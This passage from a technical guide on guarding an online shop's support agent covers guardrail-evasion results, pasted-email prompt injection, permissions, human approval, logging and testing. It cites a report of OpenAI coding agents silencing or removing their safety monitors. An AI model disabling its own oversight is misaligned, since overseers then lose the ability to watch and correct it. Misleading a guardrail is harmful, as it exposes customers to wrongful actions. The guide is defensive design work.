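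On cases held out of training, the repair cut successful evasions from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. Ordinary performance changed little. The model caught 47% of harmful items before the repair and 46% to 47% after it, while the false-alarm rate fell from 5.9% to just over 5%. Kanwat's statistical test couldn't rule out a small loss in accuracy. The repair wasn't meant to improve the model's judgement, because it trains the model on its own earlier scores, including the wrong ones.

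In an adaptive test, an attacker who knew about the repair and adjusted each attempt based on earlier results still succeeded on 47 of 50 items. The attacker could see the guardrail's score, which a customer normally can't, so a real shop's guardrail might do better. Even so, the repair doesn't justify letting a guardrail model alone decide whether a determined person gets what they want.

### Making the guardrail's errors more independent

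Choosing a guardrail from a different model family probably helps a little. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of multiple-choice questions, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy, so most of the agreement remains when the guardrail comes from a different company. Yang likewise found no clear advantage in mixing companies.

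Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared failure than the company name. They measured how well the raw answers of two models compress together, since a compression program saves more space when two texts share patterns. Across 38 models, the least similar pairs by this measure still failed together more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

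A shop can apply this idea without a compression program by collecting the forbidden test messages that its agent complies with, running them through several candidate guardrail models, and choosing the model that misses the fewest. That model could have a slightly worse overall miss rate than another candidate, but it would still be the better choice if its false-alarm rate is acceptable.

Giving the guardrail a narrower input can help more, because text that never reaches the guardrail can't mislead it. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to give a separate reviewer the exact action the agent proposes and only the context needed to judge it. If a support agent's guardrail worked this way, a misleading sentence on a product page could fool the agent but wouldn't reach the guardrail.

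The pasted email is harder to handle because it is part of the customer's message, which the guardrail needs to tell whether the customer wanted a cancellation. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the software company Coralogix, suggests that developers measure whether extra context improves the agent's work and whether it increases policy violations. If it adds little but raises the risk, they should leave it out. Developers can use the same test to decide how much context to give a guardrail.

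Developers can also separate the policy from the untrusted text by putting the policy in the system message, a part of the prompt that many models reserve for the developer's instructions. But one of the five models that Kanwat tested had its policy there, and this didn't protect it. Special markers around the untrusted text didn't help an untrained model either: evasion succeeded in 76.8% of cases with them and 75.0% without. In the adaptive test, a model trained with the markers as well as the repair failed on 34 items instead of 47. Separating the policy from the text is good practice and takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it makes an ordinary guardrail model much harder to mislead.

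The guardrail model shouldn't have any tools. OpenAI's homework checker has none, so if a message misleads it, the worst it can do is return a wrong verdict. A checker that could look up orders or send messages might do damage of its own. Removing the tools prevents that damage but doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

The main agent shouldn't be able to change the guardrail's settings. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which its agents switched off safeguards during ordinary coding work. One agent silenced a safety monitor's alerts, and the other removed its monitor. A support agent whose only tool is `cancel_order` can't do this, but an agent that can edit files or deploy software might be able to. The guardrail's policy, threshold and on-off switch should therefore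 be stored where the agent's account can't change them. If the shop uses a coding agent to maintain the support agent, a person should approve any change to the guardrail.

### What code and permissions can decide

Code can check some conditions without interpreting language, such as whether order 123 exists, whether it belongs to the logged-in customer, and whether it has shipped. The customer's identity has to come from the login, because anyone can type another person's name into a chat. A message that misleads both models can't change the result of such a lookup.

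An ownership check is a stronger kind of rule than the ones Yang tested because it uses the shop's own records. Yang's rules search the text of the action, so unusual wording can get past them. If 400 of the 600 requests that got through in the example would have cancelled somebody else's order, the ownership check would stop all 400, no matter how closely the two models' errors are related.

Permissions limit the damage when every other check has failed. Assaraf writes that "more context should improve the agent's knowledge, not expand its authority." If a support agent's login can cancel any order in the shop, one misunderstanding could affect thousands of customers. If the login covers only the orders of the customer in the chat, the same mistake can affect only the two or three orders that customer has open.

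Anthropic also recommends isolating an agent when a model checks its actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may still allow some risky actions, and continues to recommend using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which shuts an agent off from most of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

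Checks on an order belong at the tool call, where the program has the exact action the agent is about to take. If a customer writes "Cancel my last order", an input guardrail can check the request but not the order number, because the agent hasn't chosen one yet.

Fixed rules can't reliably answer questions that depend on meaning. The shop's records show who owns order 123, but not whether the customer asked to cancel it or was only complaining. A developer could require the word "cancel" in the message, but the pasted email contains that word, and a customer who does want to cancel might write "I don't want this anymore" instead. A model or a person has to judge questions like these.

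### When should a person approve the action?

A person can ask the customer what they meant, and may notice that the apparent request came from a pasted email. Human review is often worth the delay when an action can't be undone, but people get worse at approving things when they have to do it often.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, though most of the commands are probably safe. In the company's study, testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. According to a summary of the study by the software vendor Hyrax, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If these figures are typical, a tired reviewer is a far weaker check than the model.

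Some human review is still worth keeping. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People have opinions about plans, and they see far fewer of them than individual commands. The agent may also propose bad plans more often than bad commands, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the common experience that people read forms less carefully after they have seen many of them.

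Too many approvals also make the agent pointless. Assaraf says that requiring approval for every action on a live system stopped agents from doing even basic investigation. His company lets approved read-only queries run automatically, checks reversible changes more tightly, and keeps human approval for actions that are irreversible or could have wide effects.

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 messages a day and 100 of them lead to a cancellation. An employee who had to approve all 100 would probably be clicking without reading by the fiftieth. If the shop sent staff only the cancellations of orders above $500, there might be three a day, and someone could read those properly.

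### Cancelling an order without relying on a verdict

For the other 97 cancellations, the customer is the best person to ask. The version of `cancel_order` below checks the order, then puts a button on the customer's screen instead of cancelling the order.

```python
@function_tool
async def cancel_order(ctx: RunContextWrapper, order_id: int) -> str:
    customer = ctx.context.customer_id       # from the login, not the chat
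    order = await shop.find_order(order_id, owner=customer)
    if order is None:
        return "Not cancelled. This customer has no such order."
    if order.shipped:
        return "Not cancelled. The order has already shipped."
    await shop.show_cancel_button(customer, order)
    return "Not cancelled yet. The customer has to press the button."
```

The button should show the items and the price as well as the order number. When the customer presses it, the shop's website checks the login and the order's status again and then cancels the order. For an order above $500, the website could first put the request in the staff queue. The agent never has permission to cancel, and no model interprets the click. The shop must also make sure the agent has no tool that can press the button.

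The table shows how each check deals with several mistakes.

| What goes wrong | Rules on the order | Guardrail model | Customer's button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks another customer's order | Stop it | May miss it | Never appears |
| The order has already shipped | Stop it | Can't tell from the chat | Never appears |
| The agent picks the wrong one of the customer's own orders | Let it through | May miss it | Shows the wrong items, so the customer can decline |
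| The agent takes a pasted email for a request | Let it through | May make the same mistake | Appears unexpectedly, so the customer can decline |
| A student asks for help with algebra | Don't apply | Usually catches it | Doesn't apply |

With the button in place, the guardrail in front of `cancel_order` has much less to protect. If it misses the pasted email, the customer sees a puzzling button instead of losing an order. The shop might decide that this guardrail is no longer worth running and keep only the homework check.

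Some customers will press the button without reading it, but they see it rarely, it concerns their own money, and they know better than any reviewer what they wanted. The customer does have to be present to press it. If the agent answers emails overnight, the shop can send a link to the address on the account and leave the order unchanged until the customer opens the link and confirms. An order due to ship at six in the morning may leave before the customer wakes up, so the shop would also need to hold the parcel until they answer.

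## What should be logged, and how do you know the guardrail still works?

A guardrail that fails open can stop working without any visible sign, so the shop needs to log every check, including those that let a message through, and keep testing the guardrail after launch.

### One record for every check

This record describes one run of the homework guardrail:

```json
{
  "request_id": "r-48213",
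  "guardrail": "homework",
  "policy_version": "c41f09",
  "model": "small-model-2026-08-14",
  "verdict": "allowed",
  "score": 0.41,
  "reason": "The customer asks for help with a discount.",
  "duration_ms": 640,
  "error": null,
  "action": "continued"
}
```

| Field | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|
| `request_id` | Links the check to the conversation, its tool calls and any later complaint |
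| `guardrail` | Several guardrails may check the same request |
| `policy_version`, `model` | Help explain why the number of blocks changed overnight |
| `verdict` | Separates "allowed", "blocked" and "no verdict" |
| `score` | Lets a developer try a different threshold on past traffic |
| `reason` | Helps staff sort wrong verdicts into groups |
| `duration_ms` | Reveals slow checks that an average would hide |
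| `error` | Separates an expired key from a timeout |
| `action` | Records what the application did, which may differ from the verdict |

The model field should hold the exact version that answered, because a developer may request a general name that the provider can later point at a newer version. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* has separate fields for the model requested (e.g. `gpt-4`) and the model that responded (e.g. `gpt-4-0613`). It comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines shared formats for monitoring data.

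A "blocked" verdict with the action "continued" is normal during a trial but alarming afterwards. Under parallel execution, the action might be "stopped after `cancel_order` ran", and the shop can count those cases to decide whether it needs blocking execution. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes a similar record for NeMo Guardrails, where one engine logs whether the input checks or the main model finished first when they run at the same time.

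### Why "no verdict" needs its own value

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 messages a day, and one day the provider retires the guardrail model at noon.

| | Normal day | Model retired at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 976 | 488 |
| Blocked | 24 | 12 |
| No verdict | 0 | 500 |

If the log recorded only a true-or-false tripwire, the second day would show 988 requests let through and 12 blocked, which looks like a day with fewer students. Logging three values lets the shop set an alert for when "no verdict" exceeds, say, 2% of an hour's checks.

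Some logging tools make it easy to mistake a crash for a pass. In an experimental engine for NeMo Guardrails, the field `rail.stop` is true when a check blocks a request and absent when the request passes or the check crashes, so a developer has to look at a separate error status to tell the last two apart. NVIDIA also notes that one way of calling this engine produces no trace data, and that the data is lost without warning if the application hasn't configured somewhere to send it. The shop should therefore compare the number of guardrail records with the number of requests each day.

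The log should include allowed requests, because any request the guardrail wrongly let through will be among them. A log of only blocked requests can reveal false alarms, but it won't show an algebra problem that got through. The shop also needs the number of allowed requests to calculate what share it blocks.

### What the written reason can and can't explain

If the reasons given for 60 of 100 false alarms mention an equation, a developer can read those 60 together and perhaps find that most are about quantities in an order. This is much faster than reading the false alarms at random.

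The reason doesn't prove what caused the verdict, because even a reason written before the verdict can leave out something that influenced it. To test a suspected cause, the developer can change the message and run the check again. If "2 boxes + 3 boxes = 5 boxes, but only four arrived" gets blocked and the same complaint without the plus sign passes, the plus sign probably matters. If both get blocked, the cause is something else, even if the reason mentions the plus sign. The developer should run each version several times, since the verdict can vary.

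### Keeping customers' messages out of the log

Customers type names, addresses and sometimes card numbers into a chat window, and some of the students who paste in homework are probably children. A log of every message collects all of this in one place, where a thief or a curious employee can read it.

OpenTelemetry warns that messages to a model are likely to contain personal data, and makes recording them optional. NVIDIA turns content recording off by default. Its experimental engine also treats the reason for a block as content, which is sensible because a reason such as "Anna Berg asks about her son's algebra test" repeats what the customer wrote. Error messages can also repeat the customer's words. When the library records a failed web request, it keeps the error's type but not its text.

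The shop can store the text for only a small share of requests and keep the other fields of the record for every request. Before saving the text, it can replace card numbers, email addresses and phone numbers with labels. It can delete the text after 30 days and let only the people who review verdicts read it. Keeping the text in a separate store, linked by the request identifier, makes deletion easier. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, recommends settling these rules, including where the data may go, before turning on content recording.

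Some developers instead store a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which lets them count repeated messages without keeping the words. But anyone can calculate the hash of "Cancel order 123" and look for a match, so short messages aren't well hidden unless the calculation includes a secret key. The shop also still needs some readable text, because nobody can judge from a hash whether the verdict was right.

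### How the Agents SDK reports results

When a run finishes normally, the SDK attaches a list of guardrail results to the run's result. When a tripwire stops the run, the exception contains the guardrail result. Code that logs only in the `except` block therefore records only blocked requests. If the guardrail function raises an error, it returns no result to log.

The only field in a guardrail result that can hold the score, the versions or the time taken is `output_info`. The simplest place to write the log record is a `finally` block inside the guardrail function, because Python runs that block whether the check succeeds or fails. The application adds the action later under the same request identifier, because the action happens after the guardrail function has finished.

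The SDK also produces a trace, made up of timed steps called spans. A guardrail's span contains the guardrail's name and whether its tripwire triggered. By default, the trace also includes the models' inputs and outputs, so a shop that masks its own log may still be keeping every message in its traces. Setting `trace_include_sensitive_data=False` leaves that text out.

A trace can also lose a verdict. In the bug behind pull request 1921 to the SDK, the agent's streamed reply could finish and close the trace before the guardrail returned its verdict. The slowest checks were the most likely to be missing, so anyone timing the guardrail from these traces could have underestimated how long it took. A developer can test for the problem by pairing an agent that answers immediately with a guardrail that waits two seconds, streaming the reply, and looking for the verdict in the trace.

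### Is there a standard record for guardrail results?

Companies don't seem to share a finished standard for logging guardrail verdicts. The closest is OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which has fields for the evaluation's name, a label such as "pass" or "fail", a score, an explanation and an error type. A team could record a missing verdict as an error with no label.

But OpenTelemetry defines this record for judging a model's output, and recommends attaching it to the operation that produced the output. When a blocking guardrail stops a request, the main agent hasn't produced any output, so the record has nothing to attach to. The record also has no field for the policy version or for what the application did next. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists operations such as chat, retrieval and tool calls, but not guardrail checks.

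These definitions are still changing. Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release by August 21.

Other formats cover parts of the problem. OpenInference, a competing set of names documented by the monitoring company Arize, has a span type for guardrails. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a format for security logs, added support for AI operations in March 2026, according to AWS. lmodel's description of the format lists one new field for the model and one for the message context, but no field for a verdict.

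Microsoft has built its own guardrail record on top of OpenTelemetry. It holds the decision, a reason and any number of findings, each with a risk category, a severity and a score. A finding can also include the policy that triggered it and that policy's version, according to Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*. If a request passes without findings, this part of the record may not contain a policy version.

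Microsoft's sample code starts the record with the decision "allow" and changes it to "deny" after the check. A crash during the check could leave "allow" in the record. A team writing its own record should start with "no verdict" and change it only when a verdict arrives.

### A labelled set before launch

Before launch, the shop needs a set of messages that people have labelled as forbidden or permitted. It should include plain algebra problems, ordinary support requests and the cases in between, such as the homework planner and the percentage discount. Two people should label each message separately, because disagreement over a case like the discount means the policy needs to be clearer.

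With 300 forbidden messages, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. With 1,000 permitted messages, a measured false-alarm rate of 2% has a margin of about 0.9 points. A few dozen examples are enough to find a broken policy, but too few to choose between two decent ones.

To keep their test separate from the work of writing the policy, Park and colleagues divided 2,000 prompts into a set for drafting the policy, one for improving it, a hidden set, and a final test that they ran once. They kept prompts from the same template in the same set. If "solve 2x + 3 = 11" helped the developer write the policy, "solve 3x + 5 = 14" would be a poor test of it, because the two differ only in their numbers.

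### A trial in which nothing gets blocked

Next, the shop can run the guardrail on real traffic and log its verdicts without acting on them. In the Agents SDK, this takes one change to the last line of the guardrail function:

```python
tripwire_triggered=ENFORCE and outcome is Outcome.BLOCKED
```

While `ENFORCE` is false, the function never stops a run. A shop that gets 1,000 messages a day would get 14,000 in two weeks. If 0.5% of them are forbidden homework requests and the guardrail has the error rates from the example above (10% misses and 2% false alarms), it would flag about 63 homework requests and 279 innocent messages. Staff can read all 342 in an afternoon and learn that four out of five refusals would have been wrong, before any customer sees one.

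A trial gives less information about people who try to get past the guardrail, because users have no reason to reword a message that already gets through. It also leaves the agent unprotected. That is acceptable for a guardrail against homework requests, where a miss costs a cent. A guardrail in front of `cancel_order` should be trialed only while a human reviewer, or the customer pressing a button, still confirms each cancellation.

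### Planted messages and deliberate faults

After launch, the shop can run a small program that submits two test messages every hour, an algebra problem that the guardrail should block and a question about delivery times that it should allow. This would catch a retired model, an inverted tripwire or a guardrail attached to the wrong agent within about an hour.

The planted messages should be easy to catch. If the guardrail missed 10% of them at random, an alert after two misses in a row would still go off falsely every four or five days. The messages should also vary a little, because an application that stores verdicts might answer from its cache without calling the model. NVIDIA's default engine records whether each answer came from the cache. The program should use a test account with no real orders and mark its requests in the log so that nobody counts them as real traffic, but the guardrail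 model mustn't see that mark.

Faults need a separate test so that the shop knows what its code does before an outage. In a test copy of the application, the developer replaces the guardrail model with a fake one that answers too late, refuses the connection, reports an expired key, returns a refusal instead of a verdict, or stops halfway through its JSON. For each fault, the developer checks what the customer sees, whether a fake `cancel_order` ran, and what the log contains. With the three-outcome code, the homework check should let the message through, the tool should not cancel anything, and the log should show "no verdict" with a different error for each fault. The developer can also check that the alert reaches somebody.

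### Running the tests again after a change

The shop should rerun the labelled set whenever the model, the prompt, the policy or the threshold changes, even if the change looks harmless. When Park and colleagues rewrote their policy as JSON with the same content, the share of sensitive prompts the guardrail stopped fell from 96.5% to 92.7%, and false alarms fell from 3.0% to 1.3%. When they removed one definition from the policy, the share stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points.

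They also recorded a hash of the final policy file. If the `policy_version` is a hash, it changes automatically with every edit, so a developer can't forget to update it. OpenAI also recommends storing policies as versioned code and using results from both ordinary and adversarial runs to improve them. But once a message has been used to improve the policy, it is no longer a fair test of it, so the shop needs to set some messages aside for testing.

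The easiest way to compare two versions is to run them on the same messages. Say the new version catches 12 forbidden messages that the old one missed, but misses 4 that the old one caught. The messages on which both versions agree don't show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 16 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen 7.7% of the time. The new version is probably better, but the developer should test more messages if the decision matters. McNemar's test, which Park and colleagues used to compare the two forms of their policy, uses this reasoning.

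A provider can also update a model without notice. An alert on the `model` field catches this if the provider reports the new version, and a weekly rerun may catch it if the provider doesn't.

### Finding misses in a sample of allowed requests

None of these tests measures how many forbidden messages get through on an ordinary day. For that, somebody has to read allowed requests. In the base-rate example, the guardrail allowed 975,600 requests, and 500 of them were misses. If staff read 2,000 of the allowed requests at random:

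```
misses expected in the sample:  2,000 x 500 / 975,600      = 1.0
chance of finding none:         (1 - 500 / 975,600)^2,000  = 36%
```

Finding none is therefore quite likely, and it proves little. To see how many misses could still be there, look for the miss share *m* at which an empty sample would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 - m)^2,000 = 0.05
m = 1 - 0.05^(1/2,000) = 0.0015
975,600 x 0.0015 = about 1,460 misses
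```

The sample shows with 95% confidence that there are at most about 1,460 misses, almost three times the real number. With 4,500 correct blocks, 1,460 misses would mean the guardrail lets through nearly a quarter of all forbidden requests. Dividing 3 by the number of messages read gives a quick approximation of the formula's result.

This also explains a perfect score in Park and colleagues' study. Their guardrail made no mistakes on the hidden set of 217 prompts, then missed 13 of 368 sensitive prompts (3.5%) in the final test. If the hidden set had the same proportion of sensitive prompts as the final test, it contained about 86, and a guardrail with a miss rate of up to 3.4% could plausibly miss none of them.

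To expect 20 misses in a random sample, the staff would have to read about 39,000 messages, which takes 108 hours at ten seconds each. They can find misses faster by reading more of the messages that the guardrail nearly blocked. With a threshold of 0.50 and the scores from the earlier example, a sample might look like this:

| Score | Allowed requests | Real misses | Messages read | Misses found | Each message read represents |
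|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 40,150 | 350 | 1,000 | 9 | 40.15 requests |
| Below 0.30 | 935,450 | 150 | 1,000 | 0 | 935.45 requests |

The staff read 2,000 messages, as before, but find nine misses instead of one. Because they read a much larger share of the high-scoring messages, each miss has to count for the number of requests it represents:

```
weighted estimate:    9 x 40.15 + 0 x 935.45  =   361 misses
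without the weights:  9 / 2,000 x 975,600     = 4,390 misses
```

The weighted estimate is somewhat below the real 500, while the unweighted one is almost nine times too high.

This sample improves the estimate modestly. Its typical error would be about 390 misses, compared with about 490 for the random sample. Reading 500 messages near the threshold and 1,500 of the others would reduce the error to about 350. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from messages with low scores, where there could still be about 2,800 misses even if none turn up in the 1,000 messages read. The uncertainty is greater if the guardrail is often wrong with high confidence, because more of its misses then have low scores.

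The application can sample messages as they arrive, keeping the text of about one in 40 near the threshold and one in 935 below it. The shop would then store about 26,400 texts, including the 24,400 blocked messages, instead of a million.
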